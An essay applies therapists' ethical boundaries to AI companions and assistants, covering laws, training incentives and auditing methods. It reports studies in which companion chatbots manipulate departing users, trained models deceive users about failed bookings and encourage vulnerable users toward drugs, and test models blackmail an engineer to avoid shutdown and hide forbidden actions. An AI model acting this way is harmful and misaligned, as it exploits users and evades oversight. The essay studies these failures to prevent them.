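A therapist has a multiple relationship with a client if the therapist is also, say, the client's landlord or the business partner of the client's sister. The 2017 code of the American Psychological Association (APA) forbids such relationships if they would foreseeably impair the psychologist's work or risk exploiting or harming the client, and permits the rest. A separate standard in the APA code forbids exploiting clients. The draft code of the American Counseling Association (ACA) bars counsellors from taking commissions for referring clients to other professionals.

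A chatbot can be an adviser, a friend, a shop and an advertising channel in the same conversation. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues give the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it. Deciding which role's norms should apply gets harder as the product becomes more general.

Banning assistants from having multiple roles would make general assistants impossible. A more workable rule would stop the company from using what a user tells an assistant in one of its roles to profit from her in another. Suppose Leah, the lonely user who bought a chatbot upgrade, mentions that she hasn't slept properly since her divorce. The chatbot may suggest ways to sleep better, but the company shouldn't use her remark to show her mattress advertisements or steer her to a dating service that pays the company a commission.

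The same reasoning applies to memory. Therapy depends on continuity, so most clinicians would find extreme one writer's view, mentioned by Gutheil and Gabbard, that therapists violate a boundary if they bring up earlier sessions. They do object to a therapist who trades shares on information from a session. A chatbot may therefore remember Leah's divorce to help her, as long as she can see and delete what it has stored and the company doesn't use it to sell her things.

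Constant availability is harder to judge. Therapists disagree about phone calls between sessions. Some think calls are necessary for patients who panic when the therapist seems to have disappeared, while others allow them only in emergencies. A chatbot that always answers may comfort such people, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn to calm themselves. Manzini and colleagues raise the possibility of reminders for adults after prolonged use and firmer parental limits for children. A fixed limit for adults would cut off both a novelist at work and someone in crisis.

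The ACA's draft prohibits sexual or romantic relationships with current clients, their partners and their relatives. The ban lasts five years after professional contact ends, and longer if the relationship would be exploitative or harmful. According to *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, the clinician is always responsible for keeping the boundary, even if the client demands to cross it. One reason is that a client can't easily refuse someone she depends on.

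This ban doesn't fully apply to AI, since some adults deliberately choose a romantic companion app and aren't seeking treatment. But a product that offers help with mental health shouldn't also offer romance, and no product should offer romance to children. A company that sells romance to adults still shouldn't use their attachment to get more money from them.

### When the work is over

Under the ACA's draft, counsellors must end the relationship when it becomes reasonably apparent that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. They must prepare the client for the ending and recommend other services where necessary, and they must not abandon clients. The duty to end the relationship protects clients from a counsellor's financial interest in continuing it.

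Chatbot companies have a similar interest. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that the incentive to maximise engagement, particularly as assistants begin to carry advertising, may lead chatbots to emotionally manipulate users into spending more time with them.

A chatbot's equivalent of ending therapy should be to drop a subject rather than close the account, since a user who no longer needs emotional support may still want recipes. After several calm weeks, the accountant's chatbot could say, "You haven't sounded upset about your father lately. Shall I stop asking about him?" If she is no better after months of conversation, it should tell her so and suggest a person who might help.

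The therapist's duty not to abandon clients also has an equivalent for AI companions. Manzini and colleagues describe users of the companion app Replika who felt they had lost their best friend when the company discontinued some features. A company that encourages attachment should give users notice before it changes or withdraws a companion, and help users who are distressed by the change find other support.

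### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation with a chatbot. Users said goodbye before leaving in 23 per cent of conversations with one older chatbot and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other sets, and did so more often in longer conversations. The company can tell from a farewell exactly when it is about to lose the user's attention.

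The researchers tested six popular companion apps in 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye, so the "real farewells" described in the abstract did not come from people. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to these goodbyes contained at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none. So a companion app can avoid such tactics, but one example isn't enough to attribute this to the wellness focus.

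The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also claimed to need the user, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or continued as if the user had not said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a prewritten goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the manipulative messages or a neutral goodbye, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way.

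| Companion's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

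All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best, drawing about 16 times as many further messages. (The abstract's figure of 14 times is the increase.) Statistical analysis suggested that curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't require a long relationship.

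Some of the extra activity was people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were going. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because an ordinary goodbye closes a conversation while almost any question invites an answer. A control reply such as "Same time tomorrow?" would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of being asked a question. The experiments show that a chatbot can keep people from leaving for a minute or so, but not that this makes them dependent or changes what they want.

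The ratings of intention to quit are more worrying. Clinging and coercive messages made people more inclined to quit, but the hint, which was the most effective tactic, did not. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such subtle tactics may escape notice, yet participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they apparently recognised it and didn't mind enough to leave. A company that relied on cancellations to identify problems would drop the clinging messages and keep the hints.

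When a user says goodbye, the chatbot should say goodbye, unless the user has just said something that suggests they are in danger.

### The objection that users are not clients

A company could reply that its users never asked for treatment and that nobody promised them any. Most want help with things like a spreadsheet or a recipe. Adults are also free to choose who or what they talk to, and a chatbot that kept a therapist's professional distance from everyone would be tiresome.

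A chatbot may also have less power over people than a therapist. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, argue that therapists can help people partly because they are human and society recognises them as health professionals. If a chatbot is neither, people may give its warmth and advice less weight. This is plausible, but several experiments have found that a few minutes with a chatbot can change people's beliefs, so its lack of a licence does little to protect people from its influence.

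Using a chatbot doesn't make someone a client, but the reasons for a therapist's boundaries depend on the relationship, whatever either party calls it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, sorts the norms of relationships into care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. Most human roles combine only some of these.

A teacher has authority over pupils and should change some of what they care about, for example by getting them to enjoy poetry. But that authority is limited to a subject and ends with the course. A friend may ask someone to stay a bit longer and never has to end the friendship. Friends also get tired, need help themselves and can be hurt, which limits how much either can take from the other. A salesperson may try hard to persuade a customer, but the customer knows what the salesperson wants and hasn't told him about private matters such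 as her divorce.

Leah trusts her companion as she would a friend, but it has a salesperson's aim and knows the kind of private things she would tell a therapist. She would object to a person who combined all three. Manzini and colleagues add that ordinary sanctions, such as disappointment or a loss of trust, don't affect an AI assistant, so she can't restrain it as she could a friend.

Manzini and colleagues propose that relationships with AI should respect four values that also apply between people: benefit, flourishing (personal growth), autonomy and care. These values set a minimum standard, beyond which people can choose the relationship they want. A companion could make Leah less lonely every evening, yet hinder her growth if its constant agreement makes other people harder to put up with. They recommend that developers avoid deliberately creating emotional dependence and look for ways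 to test for it. They also suggest that therapists' mixture of friendliness and emotional distance could serve as a template. Flourishing needs careful handling, since a developer could use it to impose an opinion about how Leah should spend her evenings.

### When stricter rules should apply

Some boundary rules take almost nothing away from ordinary users, so they should protect everyone. Examples include rules that stop a chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving, presenting a purchase as necessary to save the relationship, or recommending products without disclosing a commission. Rules that restrict what users can do should apply only when a threshold is met.

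The threshold for disclosure could be met when a person shares something they would expect a therapist to keep confidential, such as a history of abuse. The company should then never use that information for advertising or sales, because it remains sensitive after the conversation ends.

Dependence is harder to recognise. Someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot may be lonely, or she may be using it to write a novel. Better signs are that she says she can't cope without the chatbot, has given up friends or activities for it, or has tried to cut down and failed. The chatbot should then stop initiating conversations and help her spend time with other people, while still replying when she writes to it.

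When someone asks a chatbot for help with panic, grief or thoughts of suicide, the chatbot is doing part of a therapist's job, whatever its company calls it. During that conversation, it should not engage in romance or sell anything. It should check whether it is helping and suggest human help when it isn't. When the same user later asks for a recipe, it can go back to being an ordinary assistant.

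To apply these thresholds, software must examine intimate conversations for signs of trouble, which is itself intrusive. This is another reason to put as much protection as possible into the rules that apply to everyone.

### What the professions and the law have done

Professional bodies are worried about dependence. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Eighty per cent were concerned that clients were becoming overly reliant on AI, and 88 per cent about the lack of clinical oversight. These figures don't show how common dependence is, because the respondents compete with chatbots to some extent and mostly see people who still need help.

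The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) says psychologists are pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users. The association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* encourages clinicians to talk with patients about using chatbots for emotional support.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) limits AI's role in therapy. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling and, under conditions, for notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. If AI assists with a recorded session, the client must give specific written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

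The act exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. It is less clear how the act applies to a general chatbot that comforts a grieving user but isn't marketed as a therapist. Companies may challenge laws like this one under *Chiles v. Salazar*.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must state that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, which is a rule about role. They also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, which is a weak version of the boundary of time. They must also take reasonable measures to protect these users from sexually explicit images and suggestions. People harmed by a violation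 can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law doesn't ban chatbots from manipulating users who try to say goodbye.

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon went further with laws that Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes as extending regulation to engagement and design. Operators in Washington must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives as examples of these techniques building romantic bonds and asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them. These provisions resemble the professional rules on sexual contact and exploitation.

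Oregon's law comes closest to a duty to let users leave. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes a ban on simulating distress or abandonment to stop a user from ending a conversation, and restrictions on rewards that prolong use. PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546* lists these among the protections for minors. According to BillTrack50, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The wording of Oregon's ban more clearly covers a companion that claims to need the user than one that hints it has "one more thing" to say, even though the hint kept people in the conversation much longer. Because Leah is an adult, she gets little protection from any of these provisions against manipulative engagement. Neither Illinois nor California requires a company to consider whether a relationship with its chatbot has stopped helping the user.

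## Training a model to respect these rules

A company can protect its users better than the law requires by training its chatbot to follow rules like these. But preference training can also undermine the rules. It teaches the model to raise whatever score the developer chooses. If that score is the user's approval over a whole conversation, the model can raise it by making her easier to please.

### How a score can reward changing the user

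Suppose the accountant sends a chatbot two messages about her father and rates each reply from 0 to 10. In each reply, the chatbot can either help her write to him or criticise him. At first she would give help a 6 and criticism a 4, because criticism makes her uneasy. But hearing him criticised once changes what she wants, and she would then give criticism a 9 and help a 3.

| Replies | Rated as she reads them | Both rated at the end | Both rated by her original wants |
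| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help twice | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Criticise twice | 4 + 9 = 13 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

If training scored only the first reply, the chatbot would help her, because that earns 6 points instead of 4. If training scored the total, it would criticise her father twice. Doing one of each earns 10 or 7, depending on the order. Changing her loses 2 points at the start but gains 3 in every later message, so over ten messages the advantage grows to 25 points. If the chatbot occasionally criticises him by chance, training will make the replies that led to higher totals more likely.

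In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proved a general condition for this in a simple case, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the AI can earn a higher average rating after the switch than it ever could without the switch, then causing the switch is the best-scoring behaviour in a long enough interaction. In the accountant's case, the average is 9 after the switch and 6 without it.

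Scoring one reply at a time would remove this incentive but not others. For example, a system scored only on the next click will keep recommending clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust its recommendations less over time. Scoring the system over a longer period would prevent this. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no scoring period prevents every kind of bad influence.

It also matters whether the score comes from the preferences a person starts with or the ones she ends up with. Judges in preference training usually rate an answer after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues compare to rating everything by the person's final preferences. Scoring by final preferences rewards influence even more (the 18 in the table). Scoring by her initial preferences can hold her to wants she would otherwise outgrow.

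Some influence has nothing to do with these incentives. A commenter on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* distinguishes influence that training rewards from accidental side effects. Three chatbots briefly led people to give more weight to success and status. That may have been an accident, and if so, a better score would not necessarily prevent it.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

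Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn harmful strategies that no one suggested. They started with a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to give in. In another, a booking tool failed out of users' sight, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a third, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

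Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from background details, such as signs of gullibility, but the result did not depend on gullibility in particular.

The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A therapist would be making the same adjustment if she stopped offering opinions after a complaint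 and steered clients through her choice of questions.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not show what produced the reply. Still, a developer can't rely on a model to detect its own manipulation if training has also changed how it explains itself.

These experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users, but they can't show how many such users exist. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the therapy chatbot mostly supported desires its users already had. The undecided users are closer to the accountant's case, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that those users' simulated feedback was unrealistic.

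In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that the model also urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that the problem came to light only when users reported it after release. OpenAI said the next month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

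Later research on correcting faults in models is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known faults, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these faults, and the improvement carried over to new tests, longer conversations and larger models. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that the study did not test whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also needed a benchmark to improve on, and a benchmark for changes in what a user wants over fourteen months would be hard to build.

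### What developers ask of their models

A developer has to define bad influence before it can train a model to avoid it. It usually does this in a model specification, a written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic published one for its Claude models, called a constitution, in January 2026. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and an October 2025 revision added guidance on emotional reliance. Both documents have clauses that resemble therapists' rules.

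| Therapists' rule | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No manipulation | Don't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason; be suspicious of influence the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing | Don't steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission |
| Respect for autonomy | Respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives | Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but respect the user's decision |
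| Boundaries | Foster only the reliance a person would endorse on reflection; care whether they have other support | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance; support the user's ties to other people |

OpenAI's clause on selective emphasis would cover a chatbot that asks the accountant only about the calls that upset her. But the clause is harder to apply if the chatbot does this by an accident of training, because it would then have no agenda.

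Anthropic's disclosure test resembles asking whether a therapist could explain a method to the client. The test is weak because the model judges its own comfort, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained could justify almost anything. The clause on reliance has the same problem as Frankfurt's account of autonomy. After fourteen months of conversation, the accountant may endorse her reliance because the chatbot taught her to.

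None of these clauses requires informed consent. A chatbot could avoid every trick, respect each of the accountant's decisions and encourage her to see her friends, yet still change what she wants without first warning her that the conversation might do so.

### One rule, from specification to behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to add the rule "ask before challenging a goal" to a chatbot's specification. The specification would also require the chatbot to accept a refusal, and would exempt emergencies and truthful answers to the user's questions.

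Even this short rule is hard to word. If the developer defines "challenge" too broadly, the chatbot will ask permission before warning someone that two medicines are dangerous together. If the definition is too narrow, the chatbot can use its choice of questions to undermine a user's goal without openly challenging it.

Next, clinicians label conversations. It is better to ask them factual questions about each reply than to have them rate it as good or bad. For example, had the user stated a goal, did the reply try to change it, and had the user agreed to that? If clinicians only rated replies, one who thinks that grown women shouldn't ring their fathers every night might give high ratings to replies that discourage the calls, and the chatbot would learn the clinician's values instead of the rule.

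Clinicians will still disagree. A cognitive therapist might consider "What would happen if you skipped a call?" an ordinary question, and a client-centred therapist might consider it a challenge. OpenAI found such disagreement when it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, including those that showed emotional reliance. In October 2025 it reported that the experts agreed with each other about 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If half the replies were acceptable, raters who guessed would agree 50 per cent of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

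OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. In difficult conversations about reliance, the experts found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The replies improved substantially, but this doesn't show that users became less dependent.

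Disagreement among clinicians matters because training can make a chatbot nearly always give the reply that only a narrow majority prefers. Suppose 60 per cent of clinicians prefer a reply that questions the nightly calls, and 40 per cent prefer one that leaves them alone. The usual formula for reward models scores the first reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1 and training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of the first reply rise by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57. A chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before training would then question the calls about 98 per cent of the time.

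Gârbacea criticises this kind of training for treating disagreement as noise. Here the disagreement is useful because the developer can see from it where the chatbot should ask the user what she wants.

The developer then builds pairs of better and worse replies. Suppose a user wants to call her father every evening and asks for help fitting the calls around her night classes. Both replies give her the same timetable. The worse one adds that she is too old to be reporting to her father, while the better one asks whether she would like to talk about how often she calls. The replies should be about equally long and warm, or the model may learn to write longer or warmer replies instead.

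If the better reply in every training pair ends by asking permission, the model may learn to ask permission for everything. Some pairs should favour a reply that asks nothing, for example when the user said no last week. Others should favour a reply that objects immediately, for example when the user is about to drive home drunk. The pairs should also include people who want less contact with their parents, so that the model doesn't learn to protect only one kind of goal.

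The developer's other rewards can counteract training on these pairs. If the score still includes user approval, criticising the accountant's father gains 1 point over two messages and 25 over ten. A 5-point penalty for breaking the rule would prevent this in the two-message conversation but not in the ten-message one. The chatbot might be penalised only once, because after the first criticism the accountant wants to hear more, and giving her what she wants no longer challenges her goal.

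Finally, the developer tests the model on cases unlike those in training. If the pairs were about families, the tests could include a novelist who wants to give up a steady job, a man considering a religious vow, and a long coding session in which the user mentions a goal only in passing. Asking the model to state the rule is a poor test, since it may state the rule correctly and still not follow it.

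In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in models they had trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to behave better in a separate test, so they had not merely memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. A developer should therefore judge a model mainly by what it does when nobody mentions the rule.

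### Teaching reasons or drilling cases

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching good behaviour. Their main tests put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour from 22 to only 15 per cent. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With more of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

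In a very different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the replies was crucial. The rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent without a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution.

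For the rule about goals, this suggests that training replies should include the reason for asking. The reply to the accountant, for example, could explain that the conversation could change how she feels about her father and that this is her decision. A model that has learned the reason may be more likely to apply it in conversations about a religious vow or a career. But blackmail and sabotage are very different from the slow influence of a sympathetic chatbot, and the researchers did not measure whether users' values changed. Training a model to give ethical advice in line with its developer's constitution could even make it more likely to impose the constitution's values on users, and tests for blackmail wouldn't detect that.

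OpenAI has also found that good behaviour can spread beyond the cases used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations behaved better on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training had not covered. The improvement persisted when testers tried to undermine it.

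Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

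These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases similar to the test improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits. Their better methods show that training can generalise, but not that it will for any particular rule. A developer should therefore assume that a rule learned from conversations about parents may fail in conversations about religion until tests show otherwise.

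### Removing the reason to change the user

Another approach is to change the score so that it doesn't reward the chatbot for changing the user. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to do this in 2022. The developer marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the AI shouldn't use it as a means to an end. Training then rewards the AI only for effects that don't pass through that part.

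In the accountant's case, the delicate part is what she wants from her father. The chatbot can earn points by writing her a better message, but not by making her easier to please. The developer scores the second reply as she would have rated it if the first had not changed her. Criticising her father twice now earns 4 + 4 = 8 points and helping her twice earns 12, so this scoring gives the chatbot no incentive to change her, however long the conversation lasts.

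To calculate these scores, the developer has to estimate her counterfactual preferences, which nobody can observe. The method also removes the reward for changing her without preventing the change. If two replies are equally helpful but one happens to turn her against her sister, they get the same score, so training doesn't steer the chatbot away from the harmful one. Carroll and colleagues examined a stricter objective, which requires the user's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. That would rule out the harmful reply, but in most of their examples the only behaviour it allowed was doing nothing.

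The largest drawback is the loss of good influence. If a man asks a chatbot to help him stop wanting to drink, the purpose of the conversation is to change his desire, but this method doesn't reward the chatbot for succeeding. The developer could make an exception for changes the user asked for or agreed to. But then the chatbot would gain by getting agreement, and might learn to ask for it when the user is tired or upset. Asking permission would need its own safeguards, such as a limit of one request and no reward for a yes.

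A simpler measure is to leave users' ratings out of training for personal conversations and have outside judges rate the replies instead. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses as it can a user's. It could still learn tricks that work on most judges, and the company would lose free data about what its users like. The accountant would lose some of her say in what counts as a good reply, and the judges' opinions about fathers could take its place.

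## Auditing a model for illegitimate influence

No matter how a developer trains its chatbot, someone still has to check whether the chatbot follows the rules and whether its users' values change even if it does. An internal or external auditor can do this in four main ways.

| Audit | What goes in | What the auditor scores | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating transcripts | Written conversations | Each reply, against therapists' rules | One-sidedness spread over many conversations; effects on the user |
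| Simulated clients | Conversations with a program that plays a user | What the chatbot does under chosen conditions | How real people react |
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to the chatbot or a control | Their values before and after | How a change came about |
| Analysis of real use | A very large sample of users' conversations | How often worrying patterns occur | What users would otherwise have wanted, and what they do later |

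### Rating transcripts against the rules of therapy

The most direct audit has clinicians read conversations and mark replies that break professional rules. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes such an audit by seven trained peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists. Over 18 months, the counsellors wrote prompts that told GPT, Claude and Llama models to use cognitive behavioural therapy, tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions, and met regularly to discuss what went wrong. The psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions, which the researchers made by taking public transcripts of human counselling and having a model write the counsellor's replies.

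The researchers identified 15 kinds of violation under five themes: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination and poor handling of crises. Several concern what clients want. One client from the Global South had broken her family's rules and was sad at having hurt her mother. The model told her that her worth didn't depend on anyone else's actions or words. A psychologist thought this reply had nothing to do with her culture, religion or values. Another user felt torn between self-care and family duty, and the model treated the problem as one of independence and personal boundaries. The model didn't openly tell either person what to value, but a clinician who knows the rule against imposing values can spot the problem.

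The study gives no rates, so it can't show whether models break these rules more often than human counsellors do. It also used models from 2024 or earlier. In the simulated sessions, the clients' messages were originally replies to a human, so the sessions didn't test how the model handles the effects of its own replies. Some of the violations are also debatable. The practitioners counted phrases like "I understand" as deceptive because a model has no self that could understand. Almost every friendly chatbot fails by that standard, so the item doesn't help an auditor tell good chatbots from bad ones.

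An audit's results depend heavily on the scoring guide. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 5 on the five general principles of the American Psychological Association (APA), which are broad ideals. The MITI codes for motivational interviewing are more exact, but they do not cover selective reflection. An auditor can detect one-sided questioning only by comparing many conversations with similar users. Real users are rarely similar enough, but the auditor can create simulated users for the comparison.

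### Simulated clients

In this kind of audit, one language model plays a user according to a written profile, and another, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a false belief or becoming dependent on it. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. They told the simulated users to provoke failures. The judge scored 13 kinds of risk, including whether the chatbot invited dependence.

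Worrying behaviour increased as the conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one, the chatbot's replies were less worrying for at least the next five turns. An audit that scores only opening replies would miss this increase.

To validate the judge, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That seems right, but the standard is low, because a correlation of 0.41 means one clinician's ratings account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in another's.

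Clinicians agree much more on narrow questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a 30-item form on how chatbots handled suicide risk, with items such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and their consensus. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had trained on the form beforehand, which probably raised their agreement. Still, an auditor who asks "Did the reply argue against a goal the user had stated?" should get more consistent answers than one who asks whether a reply is concerning.

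Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, come closest to testing all of a profession's rules. They wrote 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios based on 106 principles from Chinese professional standards, including autonomy and informed consent. A simulated client pressed the chatbot for up to 15 turns, using tactics such as starting with a small request and enlarging it. A search program looked for the tactics most likely to work. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in its first reply in 7.5 per cent of scenarios, and at some point in the conversation in 31 per cent.

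The 31 per cent is probably too high. The AI judge matched the agreed verdict of two experts in 87 of 100 conversations. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it missed 7 of 65 real violations and wrongly flagged 6 of the 35 acceptable conversations. If it made errors at the same rates with GPT-5.5, the true figure would be about 19 per cent. The result also depends on how hard the client pushes. With another model, Qwen3-32B, the rate was 31 per cent when the client chose tactics at random and 56 per cent when the search program helped. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, such rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter violations.

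It can also be unclear what should count as a violation. In one illustration, a client keeps asking for a verdict on a relationship until the chatbot recommends ending it. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to respect autonomy, but someone who repeatedly asks for an opinion has given some permission to hear one. A more informative test would be whether the chatbot recommends staying just as readily to a client who leans toward staying.

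Simulated clients suit such comparisons because the auditor can change one detail and keep the rest. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) did this with clinician-written scenarios, varying how much a teenager disclosed or whether they accepted an offer of help. To test for value imposition, an auditor could create 200 versions of the accountant who want to ring their father less and 200 who want to ring him more. If the chatbot questions the second goal three times as often as the first, it is biased towards less contact, even if every reply looks reasonable.

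However, simulated clients have no values of their own, so they can show that a chatbot applies pressure but not that the pressure changes what anyone values. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclose their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players. The chatbot may also behave differently if it detects the audit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but a model might detect a test without mentioning it.

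### Conversations with real users

Real conversations avoid these problems, but they are private. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on several scales, each running from none through mild and moderate to severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages.

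Researchers looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, how they judged right and wrong, or how they acted. For example, Claude told some users to leave partners it called "toxic" or "narcissistic", without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. It also wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Some users regretted sending them, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me".

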